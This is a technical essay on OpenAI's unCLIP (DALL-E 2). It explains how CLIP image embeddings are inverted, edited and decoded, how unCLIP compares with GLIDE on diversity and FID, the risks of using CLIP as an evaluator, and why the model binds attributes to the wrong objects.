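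$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{a_t}},\qquad x_{t-1}=\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta+\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat x$$

Here $\hat x$ is the estimate of the clean picture, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, and $a_t$ falls from about 1 for a clean picture to about 0 for pure noise. Because nothing in the step is random, one can also run it backwards, from the clean picture to $x_T$. This is called DDIM inversion, and *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023) describes it as a common way to get a code for a real image.

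Ramesh and colleagues condition the inversion on the CLIP image embedding $z_i$, so $x_T$ has to encode whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the picture. The pair $(z_i,x_T)$ is therefore a two-part code for the picture.

The noise $x_T$ has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, as many as the decoder's picture, so it could in principle hold nearly all the information in the picture. An accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that $z_i$ contains much. To find out what $z_i$ contributes, one has to keep $z_i$ fixed and change the noise.

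### Variations and interpolations

The decoder can produce variations of a picture by changing η, the DDIM setting that controls how much fresh noise enters at each step. At η = 0 it reproduces the original. As η increases, the results vary more but stay centred on the original. The CLIP image embedding $z_i$ presumably contains the details that persist and not those that change.

In the paper's examples, variations of a surrealist painting still contain a clock and still look surrealist. Variations of a logo keep its overlapping strokes and colour gradients. The exact shapes and orientations change. CLIP's embedding therefore seems to record style as well as the kinds of object in an image, which makes sense because CLIP was trained on captions that often mention both.

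This test can mislead in two ways. A detail may persist even if $z_i$ doesn't encode it, because the decoder adds it by default, as it might add a blue sky to most beaches, or because some influence of the original $x_T$ remains. A detail may also change even though $z_i$ encodes it, if the decoder never learned to use that part of the embedding.

To blend two pictures, Ramesh and colleagues rotate from one embedding to the other with spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. For two lists of numbers a and b at an angle ω, the point a fraction u of the way from a to b is

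$$\text{slerp}(a,b,u)=\frac{\sin((1-u)\,\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,a+\frac{\sin(u\,\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,b$$

If a and b have the same length, every point on the slerp path has that length too. Two random noises of this size are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint of a straight line between them has about 71% of their length. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes slerp's more natural results to the fact that it preserves length.

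The noise can also follow a slerp path from one picture's $x_T$ to the other's, so the two ends of the sequence reproduce the originals. Alternatively, the whole sequence can use one random $x_T$. The ends then don't match the originals exactly, but each new $x_T$ gives a different sequence. The paper's examples use this second method, and the intermediate pictures blend the content and style of the two originals.

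### Text diffs

A text diff edits a picture with words. It needs a caption for the current picture, with text embedding $z_{t_0}$, and one for the desired picture, with text embedding $z_t$. The difference between them, scaled to length 1, gives a direction of change:

$$z_d=\frac{z_t-z_{t_0}}{\|z_t-z_{t_0}\|}$$

The method then rotates the picture's embedding $z_i$ part of the way towards $z_d$ and decodes the result with the picture's own $x_T$, which helps keep everything else the same.

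One of the paper's examples turns an adult lion into a cub. Suppose embeddings have only three numbers, where the first separates images from text, the second represents youth and the third represents lions:

- The photo of the adult lion has $z_i$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8).
- "A photo of an adult lion" has $z_{t_0}$ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8).
- "A photo of lion cub" has $z_t$ = (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64).

Subtracting the captions gives (0, 0.48, −0.16), or (0, 0.95, −0.32) after scaling. The angle between this and $z_i$ is about 105°. Rotating a quarter of the way gives

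$$\text{slerp}(z_i,z_d,0.25)\approx1.01\,z_i+0.46\,z_d\approx(0.61,\ 0.43,\ 0.67)$$

If a photo of a cub differs from its caption only in the first number, its embedding would be (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and the edited embedding is very close to that. The modality gap causes little error here because subtracting one caption's embedding from another's cancels the offset they share.

Rotating further makes the result worse. Halfway, it is (0.49, 0.78, 0.40), which has too much youth and too little lion. At the end, it is $z_d$ itself, which describes a change rather than a picture. Ramesh and colleagues typically stop between 0.25 and 0.50 of the way.

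They also got good results with "a photo" as the starting caption, and with no starting caption at all. Nothing cancels the offset when there is no starting caption, so cancellation can't be essential, at least for small rotations. The paper shows selected examples of text diffs, including a Victorian house made modern and a winter landscape changed to fall, but doesn't measure how often the edits succeed.

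### Rebuilding pictures from part of the embedding

Ramesh and colleagues also decoded shortened embeddings, which kept only the first 20, 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 or 320 of the ordered PCA coordinates that the autoregressive prior uses. They kept the starting noise the same, so any change in the picture came from the added coordinates.

In one scene, the early coordinates seemed to convey food and perhaps a container, and the later ones turned these into tomatoes and a bottle. The embedding therefore includes fairly specific information, but much of it is in coordinates that vary little from picture to picture, so a decoder could easily fail to use it. Some of the vagueness at 20 coordinates may come from the decoder itself, because it was trained on complete embeddings, which differ from shortened ones.

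Other evidence suggests that CLIP embeddings retain much of a picture's content. When a paper label reading "iPod" leads CLIP to misclassify an apple, the decoder still generates apples from the embedding. *TrustCLIP* (2026), which treats reconstruction as a privacy risk, describes CLIP embeddings as easier to turn back into pictures than those of several other types of image network. But some of the reconstruction it discusses starts from CLIP's visual tokens. These can include patch features, which are separate vectors for parts of the picture, so they can hold more information than the single vector in unCLIP.

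### Using decoders to find what CLIP misses

*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) uses a different decoder, which steers a diffusion model towards a picture whose CLIP features match those of a real photo. One result was a wolf whose body parts were wrongly connected. The paper suggests that CLIP's encoder is largely insensitive to how an animal's body parts connect. This is better evidence than an ordinary bad reconstruction because the decoder explicitly aims to match the photo's features, and a close match would mean that the features can't be used to distinguish the malformed wolf from the real one.

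In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used an unCLIP decoder to examine single features inside CLIP's image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the encoder's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then switched on one feature at a time, decoded the result and compared it with the 16 real images that activated the feature most. The average similarity was 0.642 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.659 with their improved method. Some features produced recognisable pictures of their concept, while others produced noise. The noise may reflect the decoder's limits, since it was never trained on embeddings with a single active feature.

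With all these methods, it is hard to tell what the embedding lacks from what the decoder can't use. In *un²CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two by freezing the decoder and retraining CLIP's image encoder. OpenAI hadn't released its models, so the researchers used Stable unCLIP, an open version made from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The idea is to maximise the information that an embedding E(x) gives about its picture x, which is

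$$I(x;E(x))=H(x)-H(x\mid E(x))$$

The first term is the uncertainty about a picture before seeing its embedding, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Retraining the encoder can't change the first, so it has to reduce the second, which can be estimated by the decoder's noise-prediction loss. Li and colleagues adjusted the encoder to lower this loss over one pass through CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million images. They gave the decoder an empty caption throughout.

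They tested the result on MMVP-VLM, a benchmark of 135 pairs of images that CLIP places close together although they differ visibly. A pair counts as correct only if the model matches both images to the right captions, so guessing would get about 25%. The original CLIP model got 19.3%, below chance because the benchmark's designers had picked pairs that confuse CLIP. The retrained one got 32.6%. In numbers of pairs, out of 15 for each kind of difference, the results were:

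| Difference between the images | Original CLIP | un²CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 0 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 5 |
| State and condition | 3 | 7 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 4 |
| Position and context | 2 | 2 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 12 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 6 |
| Text | 1 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 5 |

The reconstructions also improved. Li and colleagues show pictures in which the decoder got an object's orientation or position wrong with the original embedding and right with the retrained one. The decoder was the same in both cases, so it was already able to generate these details. Its earlier mistakes came from the embedding, which either lacked the information or held it in a form that the decoder couldn't use.

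Oddly, the benchmark scores improved in every category except orientation and position. With 15 pairs in each, this could be chance. It could also be due to the text encoder, which Li and colleagues left unchanged. The benchmark requires matching images to captions, so better information about direction in the image embedding doesn't help unless the caption's embedding also records direction.

Another experiment supports the second explanation. When Li and colleagues retrained the decoder along with the encoder, the noise-prediction loss fell slightly further, from 0.3378 to 0.3376, but the benchmark score was only 27.4%. The encoder and decoder could adapt to each other and move away from the embeddings that CLIP's text encoder can match.

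### The cost of adding detail

The retrained encoder was worse at choosing the right category name for ImageNet pictures, with accuracy falling from 75.5% to 62.4%. Poorer agreement with the text encoder could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, grouped ImageNet pictures using only their image embeddings. Accuracy was 0.53 for the original CLIP and 0.41 for un²CLIP. On average over six datasets, however, the two were about equal.

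Han and colleagues argue that training for reconstruction preserves differences between individual pictures, while contrastive training brings pictures of the same category together. Simply adding the two losses worked poorly. The losses pushed the embedding in conflicting directions in 86.3% of training steps, and the MMVP-VLM score reached only 23.0%.

Their alternative gives a diffusion model one noisy picture and compares its noise predictions under different embeddings. The prediction from the picture's own embedding should be close to the true noise and to the prediction from an altered copy's embedding, but unlike those from other pictures' embeddings. This raised the MMVP-VLM score to 33.3% and ImageNet grouping accuracy to 0.66, both higher than the original CLIP's. A follow-up by the same group, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), turns the comparison into a ranking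 task and leaves out comparisons that are unreliable because the pictures may be too similar.

In the 2026 experiments, the diffusion model received a single vector for the whole picture, as in unCLIP, and no patch features. A single vector can therefore carry more detail than CLIP's does without making categories harder to tell apart. The improved encoder still failed on two-thirds of the benchmark's pairs.

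## What does generating the embedding first gain?

The main gain is variety. In OpenAI's tests, unCLIP's pictures for a given caption were more varied than GLIDE's and about as realistic, but they matched the caption slightly less well. The reasons for using CLIP in Ramesh's slides for the NYU lecture include a better trade-off between quality and diversity, and a decoder that inherits CLIP's knowledge of the world and of artistic styles.

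### The comparison with GLIDE

Ramesh and colleagues had people compare the research version of unCLIP with GLIDE in three ways. For photorealism, raters saw a picture from each model and chose the more realistic one. For caption similarity, they also saw the caption and chose the picture that matched it better. For diversity, they saw a 4 × 4 grid of pictures from each model, all made from the same caption, and chose the more diverse grid. The grids covered 1,000 captions from MS-COCO.

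Raters could also answer "Not sure". The first two tests follow the protocol of Nichol and colleagues, who counted a tie as half a win for each model, so 50% means no overall preference. The table gives unCLIP's win rate against GLIDE, with 95% confidence intervals:

| unCLIP prior | Photorealism | Caption similarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 47.1% ± 3.1 | 41.1% ± 3.0 | 62.6% ± 3.0 |
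| Diffusion | 48.9% ± 3.1 | 45.3% ± 3.0 | 70.5% ± 2.8 |

With the diffusion prior, the interval for photorealism is 45.8% to 52.0%, so the two models may well be equal. For caption similarity it is 42.3% to 48.3%, which excludes 50%. This loss is small, and the paper's abstract calls it "minimal", but it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also consistent with unCLIP's worse results on a caption about two cubes of different colours.

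The diversity result is much larger. It also depends on the prior, since the intervals for the two priors don't overlap.

However, "Which is more diverse?" is a vague question. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare sets of images whose correct ranking the researchers had fixed in advance. Raters chose from four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the question didn't name an attribute, such as the colour of an apple, they answered correctly only 30.0% of the time for sets of four images and 26.7% for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5% and 53.3%.

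These results don't transfer directly to unCLIP. Some of the test sets varied the kind of object while the attribute stayed the same, and raters probably confused the two. In OpenAI's test, both grids had the same caption, which mostly removes that confusion. But raters could still count any difference as diversity, including one that contradicts the caption. Some of unCLIP's lead on diversity could therefore come from matching the caption less closely.

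### Why guidance costs unCLIP less variety

Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, explains in terms of probabilities why guidance reduces variety. Roughly, a model with guidance scale s draws pictures from

$$p_s(x\mid y)\propto p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$$

Here p(x) is the probability of picture x, whatever its caption, and p(y | x) is the probability that picture x has caption y. The formula is approximate because guidance acts on noisy pictures at every step rather than on finished ones.

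Suppose half of all photos of roses in a vase are taken from the front and half from above, and a front view is twice as likely to have the user's caption. Without guidance (s = 1), two-thirds of the generated pictures will be front views. At s = 3, the ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 8 to 1, so 89% will be front views. A grid of 16 pictures would then have about 14 front views instead of 11.

unCLIP can settle the viewpoint earlier, when the prior generates the embedding. If the prior has no guidance, two-thirds of the embeddings will be for front views and one-third for views from above. Guidance on the decoder then strengthens the match to an embedding that already specifies the viewpoint, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1. Dieleman points out that a user who wants more variety from a guided model can vary the condition, and the prior does this automatically.

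unCLIP's pictures are more varied than GLIDE's because it generates a new embedding for each picture. Its decoder receives more information than GLIDE does, so the pictures it makes from any one embedding probably vary less than GLIDE's.

Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this with the caption "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table." They raised the guidance scale while keeping the starting noise fixed for each column of pictures, and for unCLIP they also fixed the embeddings. Each column presumably has its own embedding, since the figure's description uses the plural "latent vectors". GLIDE's pictures converged on similar camera angles, colours and sizes, while unCLIP's gained more realistic light and shadows without changing in content.

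Some of this variety is unwanted. unCLIP's vases in the figure aren't reliably green, although the caption asks for a green one.

Generating the embedding first should protect variety only in the details that the embedding records. If the embedding leaves out a detail, guidance can narrow the decoder's choice as it does in GLIDE. For example, if an embedding recorded a vase but not the viewpoint, strong guidance on the decoder could still produce mostly front views.

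### Could GLIDE just use less guidance?

Turning guidance down might preserve more of GLIDE's variety, but GLIDE can't do without it altogether. Nichol and colleagues rated versions of GLIDE on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into ratings. Guidance at a scale of 3.0 raised GLIDE's photorealism rating from −88.6 to 82.7 and its caption rating from −106.2 to 110.9. By the usual Elo formula, the guided version would beat the unguided one in about 73% of comparisons for photorealism and 78% for match to the caption.

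Ramesh and colleagues had people compare unCLIP with GLIDE at several guidance scales. At a scale of 2.0, GLIDE came very close to unCLIP on photorealism and caption similarity, but its pictures were still less diverse. This is better evidence for the two-step design than the 70.5% figure, because GLIDE no longer had a clear advantage in matching captions that could explain its lower diversity.

The paper also reports that unCLIP won on at least one of the three measures at every GLIDE setting. This is a weaker result, since unCLIP could have lost on the other two.

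Later research offers ways to keep more variety without an image embedding. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) divides sampling into three stages. Early guidance suppresses less common kinds of picture, and late guidance makes pictures of the same kind more alike. Using less guidance early and late, and more in the middle, reduces the loss of diversity. This schedule partly resembles unCLIP, which determines much of the scene before decoder guidance begins.

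Another method chooses the starting noise more carefully. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested it on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with guidance scales from 3.5 to 7.5, and it increased diversity at every scale. Some trade-off seems unavoidable, however. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that the more closely pictures already match the condition, the more natural appearance they lose with each further improvement in the match. They also find that standard guidance falls short of the best possible trade-off and that other methods can do better than standard guidance.

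GLIDE with ordinary guidance was therefore a fair comparison in 2022, but a system without an image embedding can do better. The explanation for unCLIP's variety also doesn't require CLIP. Any intermediate description could have the same effect if it fixed the scene and the system generated it without strong guidance. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test other descriptions, so their comparison supports generating some intermediate description first more clearly than it supports generating a CLIP embedding.

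### FID on MS-COCO

To compute FID, an image-recognition network called Inception first turns every real and generated picture into a list of features. The score then depends on the average μ and the covariance Σ of the features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lack of variety therefore makes the score worse, even if every generated picture looks real. For example, if the real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generated set with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 0.25.

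unCLIP with the diffusion prior scored 10.39 on MS-COCO, compared with 12.24 for GLIDE. Both results are "zero-shot", meaning that neither model had trained on MS-COCO's own training set. Removing test images that resembled training images changed the scores to 10.87 and 12.89, so familiarity with the test images doesn't explain unCLIP's lead.

In April 2022 this was the best zero-shot result. The following month, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported a better FID of 7.27 for Google's Imagen. Imagen generates pictures from the output of a language model and has no CLIP image embedding, so a good FID doesn't require one.

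Ramesh and colleagues also measured FID at a range of guidance scales. Stronger guidance hurt unCLIP's score much less than GLIDE's, which they take as further evidence that unCLIP keeps more variety. The best scores came at low guidance scales, 1.25 for unCLIP's decoder and 1.5 for GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues chose 3.0 for GLIDE in their human evaluations, so the published FIDs don't measure the pictures people like best.

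FID is also an indirect measure of the variety that the grids tested. It pools pictures from many captions, about 30,000 in GLIDE's case, so a model can score well even if it makes nearly the same picture every time for a given caption. That may be how the linear prior got the best FID when Razzhigaev and colleagues tried it in Kandinsky, even though it produces only one embedding per caption.

FID also doesn't track human judgements of quality well. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that GLIDE and another generator, LAFITE, ranked differently by FID than by human ratings. *SDXL* (2023) reports that a new version of Stable Diffusion had a worse FID than two earlier versions, although people clearly preferred its pictures. FID is still the most popular automatic measure, according to *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026),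 which also notes its poor match with human judgement. unCLIP's lead of about two FID points is consistent with greater variety, but would be weak evidence without the human comparisons.

### When CLIP is also the judge

Ramesh and colleagues used CLIP to train the prior and select between its outputs. They also used it in their evaluation by training two linear probes, which are simple models that predict something from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding.

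The first probe stood in for human raters while the researchers chose the sampling settings for each model. They trained it on 15,000 comparisons from their earlier human evaluations. If two pictures A and B have CLIP embeddings a and b, and f is the weighted sum, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{a person prefers B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{f(a)-f(b)}}$$

The second probe predicted aesthetic ratings. Its training data came from AVA, a collection of images with average scores from human raters.

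Using CLIP in this way risks circularity. If two pictures have the same CLIP embedding, a probe gives them the same score, however different they look. For example, if swapping the colours of two objects barely changed the embedding, it would barely change the score either. The probes could therefore miss the faults that a CLIP target might cause. They could also favour unCLIP over GLIDE, because only unCLIP's decoder aims to match a CLIP embedding.

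There is good evidence that this sort of problem can occur. Steering GLIDE with CLIP raised its CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, even though human raters liked the results less. Nichol and colleagues suspected that steering had produced pictures that fooled the CLIP model used for scoring. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) compared two generators that used different CLIP text encoders and found that their ranking depended on which CLIP model did the scoring.

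The risk is somewhat smaller for unCLIP because the probes used a different CLIP model from the one that supplied its target embeddings. But the two CLIP models learned by the same contrastive method and may well miss the same details. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't use CLIP scores to compare how well unCLIP and GLIDE matched captions, where the circularity would have been most obvious.

The aesthetic scores are the results most open to doubt, because they depend entirely on a probe that predicts aesthetic quality, and no human raters checked them. The language model GPT-3 wrote 512 artistic captions, and each generator made four pictures for each caption. Guidance raised the predicted aesthetic score for both generators. It also lowered recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a generated set covers, for GLIDE but not for unCLIP. The recall result doesn't depend on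 the probe, since recall compares the pictures with the training dataset.

An aesthetic probe also reflects the taste of the people whose ratings trained it. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a later CLIP-based model of the same kind. It was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. On a collection of mostly modern art, it gave cityscapes a median score of 5.97 and abstract paintings 4.94. Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Such a bias needn't favour unCLIP over GLIDE, but it makes "aesthetic quality" a narrower measure than the term suggests.

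Image evaluations still commonly use CLIP. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) lists PickScore among the scoring models built on CLIP, so the PickScore results for ECLIPSE carry a similar risk.

The FID results don't have this problem, because FID uses Inception's features and Ramesh and colleagues used FID to choose unCLIP's settings for that test. OpenAI used a CLIP-based classifier to reweight training data, but that was for the production system, so it isn't relevant here.

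People judged the direct comparisons with GLIDE, so CLIP could affect the results only through the choice of settings. The researchers used the probe to choose settings for photorealism and kept them for all three tests. This may have put GLIDE at a disadvantage on diversity, because the guidance that makes its pictures more realistic also makes them more alike. The probe may also have predicted people's preferences wrongly, leading to a poor setting for GLIDE.

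The human comparisons at several GLIDE guidance scales largely resolve both concerns. They don't depend on the probe for GLIDE's guidance scale, and GLIDE was still less diverse at the scale where it came closest to unCLIP on the other two measures. If the probe led to poor settings for unCLIP, the comparisons would only understate how well unCLIP can do.

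## Why does DALL-E 2 give objects the wrong attributes?

DALL-E 2 often failed at attribute binding, which means keeping each property with the object it belongs to. The requested objects and colours usually appeared in the picture, but a colour could end up on the wrong object or on several objects. The CLIP image embedding is probably the main cause, because CLIP's training loss hardly ever rewards recording which property goes with which object.

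### The cubes and the reconstructions

Ramesh and colleagues gave unCLIP and GLIDE the caption "a red cube on top of a blue cube". unCLIP had more trouble than GLIDE giving the two cubes the right colours. The paper shows sample pictures from both models for this one caption but doesn't count how many have the right colours, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Comparing unCLIP with GLIDE as whole systems doesn't show which part of unCLIP causes the errors. The prior may have produced an embedding for the wrong arrangement, or the embedding may be unable to distinguish the two arrangements. unCLIP's decoder also trained on roughly 820 million captioned examples, about a sixth as many as GLIDE, which could explain some of GLIDE's advantage.

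A second test in the same paper is more telling because it leaves out the prior. Ramesh and colleagues took existing pictures, computed their CLIP image embeddings and had the decoder generate pictures from those. In two of the three published examples, the colours of two objects came back mixed up. In the third, the decoder didn't reliably reproduce which of two objects was larger. (The decoder presumably started from random noise, since the noise from DDIM inversion would have restored the original colours.)

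CLIP computed the embeddings in this test from real pictures, so the error must arise in the embedding, in the decoder's use of it, or in both. Ramesh and colleagues hypothesize that the embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". The three pictures are examples of difficult cases, again without a count.

Li and colleagues' un²CLIP experiment gives the hypothesis some support, because retraining only the image encoder corrected some faulty reconstructions. However, the published corrections involve position and orientation, not swapped colours.

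### Outside tests in 2022

Other researchers soon measured how often DALL-E 2 made such mistakes. They tested the production system and had no version without a CLIP embedding to compare it with, so their results can't establish the cause.

For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote fourteen deliberately hard captions and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. One caption described a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, and only one of the ten images was correct. Another described a red ball on a blue pyramid, behind a car that was above a toaster, and all ten images were wrong. Marcus and colleagues observed that DALL-E 2 almost always showed all the objects when a caption named only two or three. It also generally showed a requested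 feature somewhere, though not necessarily on the correct object.

DALL-E 2 also often failed on simple captions. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested 15 basic relations, such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping", using 75 short prompts like "a box on a knife", with 18 images for each. When 169 people picked out the images that matched their prompts, the average agreement was only 22.2%. It was 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for those involving an agent.

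Agreement varied widely between prompts. It was 87% for a child touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could also show a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that its successes probably come from familiar combinations in the training pictures rather than from a grasp of the relation. They also found a moderate correlation of 0.39 between people's judgements and CLIP's similarity scores, and took this as a sign that CLIP is partly sensitive to relations. But the correlation may only mean that pictures with a missing object scored badly on both.

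Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied properties that spread from one object to another. They paired each test prompt with a control that removed the source of the property, and generated 12 images for each prompt. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 images, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. Over six such pairs, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of test images and 15.2% of controls. In ten more pairs, the source was itself an object. For example, "a zebra and a street" tended to produce a zebra crossing. The figures for these ten pairs were 92.5% and 6.6%.

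Rassin and colleagues chose prompts that would bring out the fault, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use, but the controls show that the extra word caused the change. One result suggests that the spreading doesn't depend on the specific word. The prompt "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, although it never uses the word "crane". The meaning of the description must have affected the rest of the scene, which fits a system that first gathers a caption's concepts and then arranges them. Rassin and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the text encoding, the picture generator or both.

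It also found that DALL-E 2 often drew both meanings of a word with two meanings, so "bat" could produce both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. This happened in 80.3% of images for 17 chosen prompts. The problem here is probably in how the system interprets the text, since the caption mentions only one bat.

*What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (Swimmer963, 2022), a pseudonymous LessWrong post based on dozens of hours with the system, reports similar problems and describes scenes with two characters as the hardest. DALL-E 2 seemed to collect the traits in the prompt and assign them mostly at random. It did better when the characters differed in exactly one trait, as in "a man and a woman". Random assignment would predict this, since either way of assigning the trait gives one man and one woman. A request for pink hair could turn the walls or clothes pink. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E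 2 still has a few problems with concepts* describes another user's attempts to generate a monk sitting beside a skeleton, in which the monk kept coming out bony. These reports are anecdotal, but they match the pattern in the controlled tests.

### A swapped caption in the batch

CLIP's contrastive loss helps explain why the embedding might fail to record binding. Suppose the embedding of a picture records only "red", "blue" and "cube". The picture has a red cube on top of a blue one. It has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch, which are about dogs, soup and other unrelated things. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss for choosing this picture's caption is

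$$-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+32{,}767\,e^{10}}\approx0.00007$$

The right caption gets a probability of more than 99.99%. Recording which cube is on top could hardly improve on that.

Now replace one of the unrelated captions with "a blue cube on top of a red cube". If the caption's embedding also records only "red", "blue" and "cube", the new caption has the same similarity of 0.30:

$$-\log\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{30}+32{,}766\,e^{10}}\approx\ln 2\approx0.69$$

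The two captions tie at 50% each, and the loss is about 10,000 times as large. CLIP could remove nearly all of this loss by making the correct caption's similarity just 0.05 higher than the swapped one's, which would reduce the loss to about 0.007.

CLIP's training rewards it for distinguishing a caption from one with the attributes swapped only when both captions are in the same batch. Even then, the loss is averaged over 32,768 image-caption pairs. If each caption has its own picture and CLIP scores both captions equally for each picture, the two pairs raise the average loss by only about 0.00004.

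Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a general version of this argument. Lo considers a simpler loss that compares each image with its own caption and one other. Let π be the share of comparisons in which the other caption is a deliberate swap, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ the share in which a random caption happens to name the same objects and attributes. Ignoring the pairing then costs at most

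$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\ln 2$$

plus a term that is tiny if unrelated captions are easy to reject. For example, if one random caption in 10 million names the same things, the cost is at most about 0.00000007. CLIP compares each image with 32,767 other captions, so at the same rate an image would meet such a caption about 0.3% of the time, and the expected cost would be about 0.002. The rate here is invented, but Lo argues that the real one is vanishingly small in captions collected from the web.

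Lo notes that the best possible model with unlimited capacity would still bind attributes to objects, because doing so reduces the loss slightly. But a real encoder has limited capacity and training time, and learning almost any other detail would reduce its loss more.

Experiments support this explanation. A "bag of words" lists what a text contains but not how the parts fit together. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed that a model can do well on existing tests of matching images and captions without using word order or composition. They suggest that a model can do well in contrastive training the same way. Adding swapped captions to the training data improves binding. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) fine-tuned CLIP this way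 on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. Its accuracy at telling the correct caption from the swapped one rose from 58% to 100%, where guessing gives 50%.

GLIDE, by contrast, is trained to predict the noise in every pixel, so its loss goes up if it predicts blue where the picture is red. Any training picture whose caption says which object has which colour can therefore help it learn to match colours to objects, even if no other picture in the batch shows the same objects with their colours swapped. This is inferred from the two losses, not measured, but it would explain why GLIDE does better with the cubes.

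### Is the information missing or misaligned?

The bag-of-words tests compare an image embedding with text embeddings. A failure could mean that one type of embedding lacks the binding information, or that both have it in forms that don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues separated these possibilities with linear probes. For each kind of object, they trained a probe to predict its colour from the embedding of a scene with two objects. They tested the probes on combinations that weren't in the training set.

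| Test on two-object scenes of coloured shapes | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct caption over the swapped one | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Name an object's colour from the image embedding | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Name an object's colour from the text embedding | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Choose the correct caption after a linear correction | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The linear correction multiplies the text embedding by a single learned matrix and leaves CLIP unchanged. This raises the score from 0.58 to 0.95, so CLIP's embeddings must already have contained much of the information about which attributes belong to which objects. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark built from real photos, a similar correction raised accuracy on swapped captions from 0.62 to 0.74.

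A probe can beat chance just by knowing which two colours are in the scene, because that narrows the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings still score much higher, at 0.96, but CLIP's advantage for text is much smaller than it appears in the table.

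This finding seems to rule out the CLIP image embedding as the cause of the wrong attributes, but that is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reconstructions. A mismatch between image and text embeddings can't explain the errors in those reconstructions, because the decoder works from the image embedding and never has to match it with a text embedding. The mismatch shouldn't be a serious obstacle when unCLIP starts from a caption either, because a single matrix of about 590,000 numbers corrected most of it in Koishigarina and colleagues' experiments, and the prior has about a billion parameters.

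A better explanation is that the embedding does contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but in a form that is hard to use. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. On one set of rendered scenes, such sums accounted for 75–84% of the variation between image embeddings. A probe can therefore detect the "red cube" part of the sum. But Uselis and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for building the "red cube" vector from "red" and "cube". CLIP seems to handle each combination more or less separately.

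This is manageable for a probe that covers only a few shapes and colours, but unCLIP's decoder would have to learn how CLIP represents every combination of object and property, including rare ones. That could explain why the probes are accurate while the reconstructions are faulty, although nobody has tested it on unCLIP itself. unCLIP's CLIP model, whose embeddings vary in unusually few directions, may also have kept less information about which property belongs to which object than the models in these studies.

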